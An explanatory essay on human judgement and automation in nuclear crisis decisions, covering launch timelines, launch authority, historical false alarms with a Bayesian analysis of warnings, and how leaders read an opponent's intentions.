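# Human Judgement and Automated Systems in Nuclear Crisis Decisions

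## How a decision to use nuclear weapons is made

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and communications links that carry warnings of attack up to a country's leaders and orders to use nuclear weapons down to its forces. The American version includes roughly 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Machines already do much of the work. Satellites detect missile launches, computers predict where the missiles will land, and encrypted networks carry the orders. People judge what the signals mean and decide how to respond. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have reopened the question of which parts of a nuclear decision need a person and which a machine could do.

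A decision to use nuclear weapons can begin, as the political scientist Peter Feaver puts it, when either the military wakes up the president or the president wakes up the military. The American system developed around the first case, in which the military wakes the president because missiles are already in the air.

### From sensor to president

An early warning system consists of the satellites, radars and computers that detect missile launches and report them to commanders. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman, the American land-based missile, wrote the most detailed public timetable of what follows a detection. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) assumes a Russian attack with land-based intercontinental missiles, which take about half an hour to arrive.

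| Minutes after Russian launch | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection | Infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rocket engines and send the data to warning teams |
| By 4 | Assessment | The teams report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America |
| 4 to 9 | Conference call | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in the advisers they can reach |
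| 9 to 10 | Briefing | The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, explains the threat and the options |
| 10 to 17 | Choice of option | The president deliberates; between minutes 10 and 15, ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight |
| 17 to 17.5 | Authentication | The president names an option and proves his identity with a code |
| 18 to 20 | Order | The Pentagon's command centre sends the launch message |
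| 20 to 22 | Execution | Crews check the message, set the targets and unlock the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | US land-based launch | Minuteman missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Impact | Russian warheads begin to explode on US territory |
| 35 to 40 | US submarine launch | Submarines begin firing, one missile every 15 seconds from each boat |

These timings are one expert's estimates, and no president has gone through the sequence with real warheads on the way. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, describes the same steps, drawing partly on interviews with General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command. But she takes several of her timings from Blair, so her account is better evidence for the order of the steps than for their timing.

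By minute four, human analysts must report how confident they are in the satellite warning, weighing the state of international relations as well as the data. American procedure also calls for "dual phenomenology", meaning confirmation from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar. On Blair's timetable, the president joins the call before the radar data arrive and so first learns of the attack from satellite data alone. Knight-Boyle notes that the president could order a launch before any radar data are available.

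Advisers may be absent from the conference, and those who join speak if the president asks them to. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) reported that in exercises and in real incidents involving North Korean and other missiles, the notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. On some occasions none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. The briefing may last as little as 30 seconds.

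The options come from the "Black Book", a set of strike plans that travels with the president in a briefcase called the "football". Knight-Boyle writes that the football also holds communications equipment, but Blair says it does not. Planners simplified the book after President Carter complained that he could not use it quickly, and a former military aide has compared the simplified version to a diner's breakfast menu. The president may reject every option, or wait. Strategic Command can draw up a small new strike fairly quickly, but lawyers still have to review it, and a new plan for hundreds of weapons would take longer than this kind of crisis allows.

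Once the president has chosen a strike plan, the people below him mostly check that the order is authentic. He proves his identity with a code on a card called the "biscuit", which does not unlock any weapons. The Pentagon's command centre then sends a message of about 150 characters containing the plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles. Launch crews compare part of the message with codes in their own safes. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles. Any two crews can launch the missiles by turning their keys, even if the other three refuse, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

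The following estimates of how long the president would have to decide are all under ten minutes, though they measure slightly different things. Blair's timetable allows seven minutes, and his earlier article gives six or less. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis subtracts the time needed to confirm the attack and launch the missiles, which leaves two to three minutes at best. Knight-Boyle's figure of "less than ten" starts from the moment of notification. When a false alarm woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, in November 1979, he believed the president would have three to seven minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

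A missile launched from a submarine near the coast leaves less time to decide. Blair puts its flight at about 15 minutes, half that of a missile from the other side of the world. Warning has always been shorter too. The satellites that the United States prepared to deploy at the end of the 1960s were expected to give 25 to 30 minutes' notice of a land-based attack, while the radars of that decade gave three to seven minutes for launches from submarines offshore. On Blair's timetable, a submarine's first warheads would land while the president was still deliberating, so he would have to skip steps to respond before impact.

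### Why the kind of weapon sets the clock

Launch on warning means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. A second strike is nuclear retaliation after absorbing an attack. The choice between them depends heavily on which weapons a country owns. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study ordered by Congress, found that the pressure to fire early arises when a warning shows that some weapons are under threat, nobody can move those weapons to safety, and there is still time to launch them. Missiles in silos meet all three conditions. Bombers can take off, given enough warning, and submarines on patrol are already hidden.

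If Russian warheads start arriving at minute 27 and emptying the silos takes five minutes, the first Minuteman must launch by minute 22. Crews need two minutes before that, and transmitting the order takes about two more. The president must also be authenticated, so he has to decide by minute 17. This deadline does not apply to submarines. In Blair's timetable they begin firing only after the first Russian warheads have exploded, and he writes that they could wait months for an order.

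Blair concluded that the United States should give up both silo missiles and launch on warning. He described officers "jamming" the president, or pressing him to authorise retaliation at once, and quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who called the system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Chambers and colleagues disagree, arguing that launching is an option, never the default, and that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on it. If an attack threatened only a few silos, they argue, hundreds of other missiles would remain and the president would have little reason to hurry. Only a massive strike on the whole force would leave him just minutes to decide, and they judge that extremely unlikely. They would keep the option because an enemy who cannot count on destroying the missiles in their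 silos has less reason to attack them.

Both sides may be right about different things. Chambers and colleagues describe what a calm strategist would conclude from the balance of forces, while Butler and Blair describe how the procedure affects someone taking part in it. Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that short deadlines raise the risk of miscalculation. They also note that, even with submarines, a president who expects to die or lose contact with his forces may want to give the order while he still can. A secure second-strike force allows longer deliberation only if someone with the authority to decide also survives.

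### Who can give the order

In the United States, only the president has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. The president does not need the agreement of anyone else, including the secretary of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), which compares the nine nuclear-armed states, distinguishes authority, the legal right to order a strike, from ability, the physical means to carry it out. An American president has the authority but not the ability, because officers must transmit the order and crews must turn the keys. This division makes an unauthorised launch very hard, but it gives no one a formal say over a launch the president has ordered.

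Russia's arrangements are less clear. Its 2014 military doctrine assigns the decision to the president, but he, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff appear to prepare the authorisation together. The president and the minister each have a communications briefcase called a Cheget, and the chief of the General Staff probably has one too. The General Staff holds the launch codes. Lewis and Tertrais leave open whether the minister and the chief merely validate the president's order or could block it by doing nothing. In the late 1990s, the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* pointed to the danger that the General Staff could start a missile attack without political permission. It also described a system built for launch on warning, with about ten minutes to obtain a decision.

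Britain has no missile silos, so an incoming attack creates no need to fire before it lands. Only the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, according to the UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* (2026), and the country's only nuclear weapons of its own are missiles on four submarines, which have kept up a continuous patrol since April 1969. In case they are killed, each prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" with final orders for the submarine commanders, who are to follow it if they believe London has been destroyed. The prime minister therefore decides in advance what the commanders should do in that case, without time pressure but also without knowing the circumstances.

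### Five jobs

The half-hour timetable is the hardest case for a human decision-maker, but probably not the most likely. Chambers and colleagues think an American president is more likely to face the choice after an adversary has used a nuclear weapon in a regional war, and would then have hours or days to respond. If no missiles were in flight and the president raised the subject himself, the command centre would have time to question him and call in his advisers. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he would have begun by asking why the conversation was happening.

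A slower crisis contains work that has no place in the table above. Five jobs cover most of it:

- **Checking a warning.** Someone has to establish whether missiles are really on their way or whether a sensor, a computer or an operator has made a mistake.
- **Reading intentions.** Leaders have to work out what the opponent wants and what it will do next. After a single nuclear explosion on a battlefield, for instance, they would need to know whether more were coming.
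- **Signalling.** Governments threaten and reassure each other through public statements and through visible acts, such as raising the alert level of bombers.
- **Negotiating privately.** Leaders look for a way out through channels the public cannot see. These channels need building beforehand, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) records that an American proposal for crisis communication among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had not won consensus by May 2026.
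- **Deciding.** One person, or a very few, must choose whether to use the weapons, which ones, and against what.

American military doctrine instead divides nuclear command and control into five functions, which *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists as force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. The list is sensible for running an arsenal, but it omits dealing with the other side, which is largely how a crisis ends without nuclear war.

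The jobs also overlap. An analyst who discounts an alarm because relations are calm is using a judgement about the other side's intentions to assess a warning. The same reasoning would make a false alarm more convincing during a confrontation.

### Four degrees of automation

A machine can take part in any of these jobs to different degrees. At the lowest degree, **information**, the machine collects and displays data, and a person interprets them. Today's warning satellites and radars fall into this category. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes them as semi-automated, with human operators still interpreting the data. At the next degree, **advice**, the machine offers an interpretation or proposes a course of action. For example, in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether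 it is likely to be a missile.

**Action after approval** means the machine carries out a step after a person consents. In a Minuteman launch, for example, computers aim and fire the missiles in a pre-programmed salvo, but only after the crews turn their keys. The last degree is **action without approval**. The standard nuclear example is a fully automatic "Dead Hand", which Lewis and Tertrais describe as an idea from the 1980s that nobody put into practice. They distinguish it from Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system that did enter service and kept officers in the chain.

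The boundary between information and advice depends on time. An analyst with an hour can treat what a screen shows as one piece of evidence among several, but a president with three minutes may have nothing else to go on. Shanahan warns that leaders might not even know that AI had shaped what they were hearing. American policy has concentrated on ruling out a machine that launches by itself. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, meaning that a system cannot act until a person approves. Congress added in its defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out such a decision. The word "informing" extends the Pentagon's promise to warning, but an officer who simply passed on a program's assessment would arguably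 satisfy it.

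## Judging whether a warning of attack is real

Checking warnings is mostly routine work. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American crews held 3,703 routine conference calls about missile warning data, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. None of the detections was an attack. The counts come from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), two US senators' investigation of a run of computer errors.

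Four command posts took part in these calls. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, received data from every sensor. Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had direct feeds from some sensors and relied on NORAD's analysis for the rest, as did the Pentagon's command centre and its alternate in Maryland. Duty officers settled most detections in a "missile display conference". If the threat looked possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers and started measures to protect the forces, which happened four times in those eighteen months. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one.

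### What officers compare

When an alarm sounds, officers check it against other sensors. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast showed a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the line. As Odom (1979) reported in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, the rules called for a conference that would have brought in Brzezinski and the secretary of defence. The duty officer held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. Odom found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. The radar had detected a real object, a rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

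The lack of a detection by a sensor is evidence against an attack only if the sensor should have detected one by then. In June 1978, an alarm came from PARCS, a radar that tracks missiles near the end of their flight. Other sensors should have detected a real attack earlier, so Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, judged an attack very unlikely from the beginning. A computer mistake had caused the alarm.

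Officers also ask whether the reported launches make sense as an attack. Hundreds of missiles that appear all at once, with no build-up, look more like a fault than a real attack. Real launches can be harder to dismiss. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands for routine training, but the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, this was enough for officers to call a threat assessment conference.

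Finally, the political situation affects how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. That likelihood, the base rate, can matter more than the quality of the sensor.

### What an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for combining new evidence with a base rate. Suppose a sensor raises the alarm on 99% of days when an attack takes place, and also on 1 in every 1,000 days when none does. (The numbers here are illustrative. Nobody has measured the 99%, since no such attack has happened.)

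If the chance of an attack on any given day in calm times is one in a million, a million days would include about one attack, which the sensor would almost certainly detect, and about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean roughly a 0.1% chance of attack. In a crisis so severe that the daily chance is one in a hundred, war would be more likely than not within ten weeks. A million such days would include 10,000 attacks, 9,900 of them detected, and 990 false alarms, so an alarm from the same sensor would mean a 91% chance of attack.

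In both cases the alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990 (99% divided by 0.1%). A second alarm from another sensor of the same quality multiplies the odds by 990 again, provided the two sensors' errors are independent. If the second sensor doesn't raise the alarm, the odds fall by a factor of about 100.

| Evidence | Chance of attack, base rate one in a million | Chance of attack, base rate one in a hundred |
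|---|---|---|
| One sensor raises the alarm | 0.1% | 91% |
| Two independent sensors raise the alarm | 49% | 99.99% |
| One raises the alarm, the other stays silent | 0.001% | 9% |
| Two raise the alarm but always share the same faults | 0.1% | 91% |

The last row matches the first because a sensor that fails whenever its partner fails adds no information. If even one false alarm in ten comes from a fault common to both sensors, the chance that a double alarm in calm times is a real attack drops to about 1%, from 49% when the sensors fail independently. Dual phenomenology is meant to avoid such shared faults by using sensors that detect different physical effects. For example, sunlight that triggers a false alarm on an infrared satellite has no effect on a radar.

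The size of the apparent attack affects the odds in the same way. Suppose half of all false alarms show only a handful of missiles, but just one real attack in a hundred would begin that way. If a warning shows only a handful, the odds that it is real are then divided by 50, and even in the severe crisis the probability falls from 91% to about 17%. But this calculation depends on knowing how the enemy would start a war.

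Real systems have produced more false alarms than the example assumes. Four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months is about one every 137 days, seven times the assumed rate. The base rate is also somebody's judgement about the other side, not an instrument reading, so two competent officers looking at the same screen could disagree enormously about what it means.

### November 1979: a test attack on live screens

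On 9 November 1979 NORAD's displays showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400 missiles. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) notes that the picture appeared at all four command posts, so it did not look like a local glitch. But the matching screens were not independent confirmation, because all four repeated a single error at NORAD, where software that simulated an attack to test the computers had somehow reached the live warning display. Newspapers blamed an operator for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls that a distortion and records that NORAD's commander could not reproduce the failure.

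Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, sent Carter an account of the incident that survives with Odom's cover note, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies in under 60 seconds, because they could compare NORAD's display with data arriving directly from the sensors. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. The threat assessment conference judged the attack spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data were on the live system for three minutes and NORAD took eight to rule out an attack. But according to the National Security Archive's headline for a later set of documents, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's account, which he wrote partly to show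 that the system had worked.

Meanwhile ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces went to higher alert. But Wright writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that both forces were on "full alert". Brown was closest to the reports from the commands, but he also had the most to gain from a reassuring answer.

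NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for running its tests, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months came through in under two months.

### June 1980: a 46-cent chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In mid-1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and did not show the error, and its officers could not see what the other posts were receiving.

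The fault first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody raised an alert. Six days later it lasted half an hour. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), by the researcher Pavel Podvig, reconstructs the following sequence from declassified records. Some times are approximate because the records disagree in places.

| 3 June, Eastern time | On the screens | What people did |
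|---|---|---|
| 2:25 am | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | SAC phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| 2:27 | | SAC sent bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:29 | SAC's display cleared | Crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine-launched missiles | |
| 2:39 | Soon afterwards, 220 land-based missiles, all marked as having already landed | The Pentagon called a missile display conference |
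| 2:49 | | The Pentagon raised it to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally reported no attack |
| 2:58 | | SAC ended its alert |

Almost everyone involved doubted the data. Hart and Goldwater, whose staff interviewed Air Force personnel, report that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the warning was false, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The scrambled data in June were easier to reject than the convincing simulation in November.

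Accounts differ on why the incident still took 33 minutes to end. Hart and Goldwater say the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this "way too generous". The officers had already agreed that the data were false, and calling the conference sent the Pacific aircraft into the air. His explanation is that the officers had checklists to follow, and none of them covered what to do when nobody trusted the display.

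On 6 June, another false warning showed 2,000 missiles on SAC's displays while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration as before to look for the fault. A software trap installed after the earlier alarm did not catch the error immediately. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews again started their engines. The conference call ended within four minutes of the first display, but SAC kept its own alert in place for another 13 minutes.

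SAC had a reason for its caution. Bombers on the ground are easy targets, and starting an engine does little harm and can be reversed, so it may be worth doing at a 0.1% chance of attack, when firing a missile plainly is not. Hart and Goldwater called SAC's caution prudent, but their defence leaves out what the Soviets might see. Journalists asked at the time whether Soviet officers could detect an American alert and respond with one of their own, and a defence official would say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

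Afterwards NORAD changed the format of the test message and installed a screen that showed what it was transmitting. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack, but now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds first in most conditions. The chip is not an entirely satisfactory explanation, because engineers could not get it to fail again under test, and Podvig points out that stray 2s do not explain why one display showed 9,000 missiles on 28 May and another showed 6 on 6 June.

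### Which night did Brzezinski's phone ring?

The best-known story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, who later became director of the CIA. In his telling, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

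The call is usually dated to 9 November 1979. Gates's mention of exercise tapes fits that date, but the hour of the call does not. A press report in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) places that alarm in the morning. Officials told the reporter that it had not seemed urgent enough to notify anyone senior, though they might have said so in any case. The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2:25 am, and the count at SAC jumped from 200 to 2,020. Odom wrote afterwards, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie", which the National Security Archive used as a headline. Kimball revised his article in 2020 using newly declassified documents and now dates the call to 3 June, though he still blames the test software, which was involved in the November alarm.

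June looks more likely, but Odom's note is not conclusive. It shows that he was on the conference line that night, but not that he called Brzezinski. The story may merge two alarms. If the June date is right, Brzezinski was preparing to recommend retaliation when the command posts already believed the warning was false, and the officers' doubts had not reached him as quickly as the missile counts.

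### September 1983: Petrov and the five missiles

In 1983, Soviet ground radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of an American attack. The Soviet Union had just brought a set of satellites called Oko into service to extend that to perhaps 30. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at a bunker south of Moscow when the satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more.

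Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the likely cause. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up, and viewed the American missile fields from a shallow angle. The designers had chosen that angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile fields in Montana and the satellite lined up. High clouds, if there were any that day, would have reflected sunlight straight into the infrared sensor, where it would resemble a rocket's exhaust. The five "launches" were probably sunlight reflected from different clouds in turn, so the later reports added little evidence of an attack beyond the first.

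Petrov decided the alarm was false because he believed the United States would start a war only with a massive strike, not with five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the new satellites and that the ground radars showed nothing unusual. The radars could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, so their readings became useful only with time. In the first minutes Petrov was relying on the size of the attack and his distrust of the satellites, whereas American officers in 1980 could consult sensor displays, which were blank.

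Accounts differ over what he did next. Kimball writes that he defied protocol by refusing to pass the alert to Moscow. Forden and colleagues say that he took no action, but that the computer may already have sent the warning to the General Staff. Officers there seem to have been telephoning him for information. In another version, he called his superiors and told them the warning was false. There is no firm evidence that Soviet nuclear forces moved.

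This is not enough to show that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war, as is popularly claimed. A warning from his bunker had to pass through at least three levels of command before anyone decided how to respond, and any of them might have recognised the error. Soviet forces at that time were also organised mainly to retaliate after absorbing an attack. On this reading of Soviet procedure, a satellite warning would at most have led Moscow to issue a preliminary command, which readied the forces to retaliate once nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

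Others think the incident came closer to causing a war. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, described a Soviet system geared to expect an attack and retaliate very quickly, and thought the incident was the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, feared that a confirmed warning might have persuaded Soviet leaders to strike first. Relations were very bad that autumn. New American missiles were about to arrive in Europe, and a NATO nuclear exercise, Able Archer 83, was approaching. Petrov could not know what Soviet leaders would do. His decision was probably not the last barrier to a nuclear launch, but it stopped a false alarm from going up the chain of command, with an officer's endorsement, to leaders who were inclined to believe it.

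The Soviet Union later added a satellite in a different orbit, over the Atlantic, to watch the same missile fields. It also detected infrared light, but clouds could not reflect the sun into both satellites at once, so the two sensors were independent of each other for this fault.

### January 1995: a real rocket

On 25 January 1995 Russian radars picked up a large scientific rocket launched off the coast of Norway. Kimball writes that it looked like the opening phase of an American nuclear attack, and from a distance it resembled a submarine-launched missile. President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had activated his mobile nuclear command system in response.

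The radars had correctly detected a rocket, and a second radar would have confirmed it. The operators could not explain the launch because Norway's notice of it had not reached them. Tracking resolved the doubt within minutes by showing that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and no missiles were launched.

A single missile would have been a strange way to begin a war, and relations between Washington and Moscow were far better than in 1983. Both facts made an attack less likely, yet the warning still reached the president. Petrov had treated a small number of missiles as evidence of a false alarm, but a single missile could also be meant to blind radars ahead of a larger strike. A small number is much weaker evidence of a false alarm when the enemy might begin an attack that way.

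### Brown's "human safeguards" and their critics

On 7 June 1980, Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the June failures "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that he considered the situation very serious. Six days later, in *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) nevertheless expressed confidence that "human safeguards" would catch every false alert, whatever its cause, and saw "no chance" of any irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. Hart and Goldwater broadly agreed, writing that the electronics had produced errors and people had corrected them.

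The political scientist Scott Sagan thought this view was far too complacent. According to the National Security Archive's summary, his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) treated the alarms as "normal accidents", failures to be expected in any system so complex. He argued that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid asking whether they had designed the command system badly. He also asked what would have happened if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political confrontation. More nervous officers might have launched the bombers or taken a more dangerous step.

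Blair argued that American planners weakened an older safeguard in the late 1970s, when they built the option of launching under attack into their war plans. The safeguard was the requirement to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already landed. Even people who check a warning carefully may have too little time to be sure it is real.

Brown also had a critic inside the White House, Odom. After the June alarms, Odom urged Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to set up an outside commission, arguing that the military could not be left to review the problem alone. He compared the American war plan to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He wanted the president to be able to ride out an attack and respond at a time he chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

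The record supports Brown up to a point. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960 and that NORAD's confidence had been "no" every time. Later alarms bring the total to about a dozen serious ones by mid-1980, and people caught them all. But a dozen is a small sample. Even if officers had a one in ten chance of believing any given false alarm, they would have about a 28% chance of getting through twelve without a mistake. The alarms of 1978 to 1980 also came outside any direct nuclear confrontation, when the base rate was low and scepticism was nearly always going to be right. The right-hand column of the table shows Sagan's case, a confrontation, where the chance of attack is still 9% when one sensor detects nothing. American officers faced several false warnings in such a confrontation, the Cuban Missile Crisis of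 1962, according to the National Security Archive. Some involved NORAD, and the warnings stayed virtually unknown for many years.

The record of false alarms also doesn't show whether officers would recognise a real attack, because an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have had the same perfect record. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews who had coped so well with stray data could have recognised a real attack that arrived just after it, but they had no answer. Making officers quicker to doubt a screen would not answer that question.

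## Reading an opponent's intentions

The base rate an officer uses to judge a warning depends on the opponent's intentions, which are harder to establish than whether a missile is in the air. Analysts can photograph silos and count bombers, but they can't observe intentions directly. A leader may hide his intentions, change them, or not have formed them yet, in which case even a well-placed spy could not discover them.

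The same weapon can also serve attack or defence. In late 1983 NATO began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany to counter Soviet SS-20 missiles facing Europe. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990) reviewed how American intelligence had interpreted Soviet behaviour in those years. Its report, *The Soviet "War Scare"*, found that by Soviet calculations the Pershings cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. The missile's range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites, but Warsaw Pact sources credited it with 2,500. A Soviet planner who believed the longer figure saw the Pershing as a weapon that could kill the Soviet leadership before they gave an order.

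### How fear feeds on itself

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of how such fears grow in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Suppose a country builds missiles because it is afraid of a neighbour. The neighbour's leaders know they have no plans to attack and assume everyone else knows it too, so they see the missiles as preparation for aggression rather than a sign of fear. They build missiles of their own, and the first country takes this as proof that it was right to be afraid. Jervis called this the spiral model. Such a spiral can end in war even if neither side wants anything the other has.

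Jervis contrasted the spiral model, in which the opponent is frightened, with a deterrence model, in which the opponent is an aggressor who takes concessions as a sign of weakness. The two models imply opposite policies. Threats restrain an aggressor but make a frightened state more frightened. Reassurance would calm that state, but it encourages an aggressor. Jervis did not think either model was right in general. Which one applies depends on the opponent's intentions, which the leader is still trying to work out.

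Ordinary habits of thought make it hard to correct a misreading of an opponent's intentions. Jervis argued that people fit new evidence to what they already believe, and that they see an opponent's behaviour as more planned and better coordinated than it is. They also find it hard to imagine that anyone could be afraid of them. The Advisory Board reported that Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, struggled to believe that the Soviets could fear an American nuclear strike, because he knew how preposterous the idea was. In an interview reproduced in *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013), Mark Palmer, a Soviet specialist at the State Department, said that many Western analysts also had a hard time seeing themselves as "possibly being a bad guy in anyone else's eyes".

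### What leaders and analysts look at

Officials in the same government may also disagree because they attend to different evidence. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compared British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s with American assessments of the Soviet Union under Carter and in Reagan's second term. Intelligence services mostly inferred intentions from military capabilities, which they had the staff and equipment to measure. Leaders relied more on their own theories about the opponent and on vivid personal impressions, especially from meeting their counterpart. Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev largely through their meetings, while the intelligence agencies kept pointing to Soviet weapons programmes.

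An opponent's arsenal and a leader's personal impressions can both mislead. An arsenal takes years to build, so its size is a poor guide to its owner's current intentions. Leaders can also be fooled in person, as Neville Chamberlain was when he left his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 thinking he could rely on Hitler's word.

In 1983 the leaders had very little personal contact to judge each other by, and Reagan held no summit with a Soviet leader until 1985. The nearest substitute was Averell Harriman's visit to Moscow in June 1983. Harriman, a former ambassador travelling as a private citizen, spent 80 minutes with the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, who alluded to nuclear war four times. According to the notes Jones published, Harriman thought Andropov had "a real worry" that the two countries could come into conflict through miscalculation. In May 1984, American intelligence analysts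 concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. They based this mainly on the absence of widespread war preparations, the kind of evidence Yarhi-Milo would expect them to use.

### Operation RYaN

The KGB tried to read American intentions systematically through an effort called RYaN, a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack". American documents often call it VRYAN, with an extra letter for "surprise". It combined a computer model that compared the strength of the two superpowers with a worldwide search for signs that an attack was coming.

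The best public description of the model comes from the Advisory Board, which drew on secret sources and did not know what the individual inputs were. The KGB reportedly began using the model in 1979. It had 40,000 weighted elements, based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The model fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale. Each month, the KGB sent the results to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body.

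| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of that point. But the Advisory Board found no evidence that anyone had tied the model to war plans, and could not tell how much it influenced the Politburo. The score of 45 may have come too late to affect what happened in November 1983.

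The model measured strength, and its analysts inferred intentions from it by assuming from the start that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. Data about budgets and labour could not test that assumption. Economic trouble inside the Soviet Union could lower the score and make an American attack seem closer, even if US leaders' intentions had not changed.

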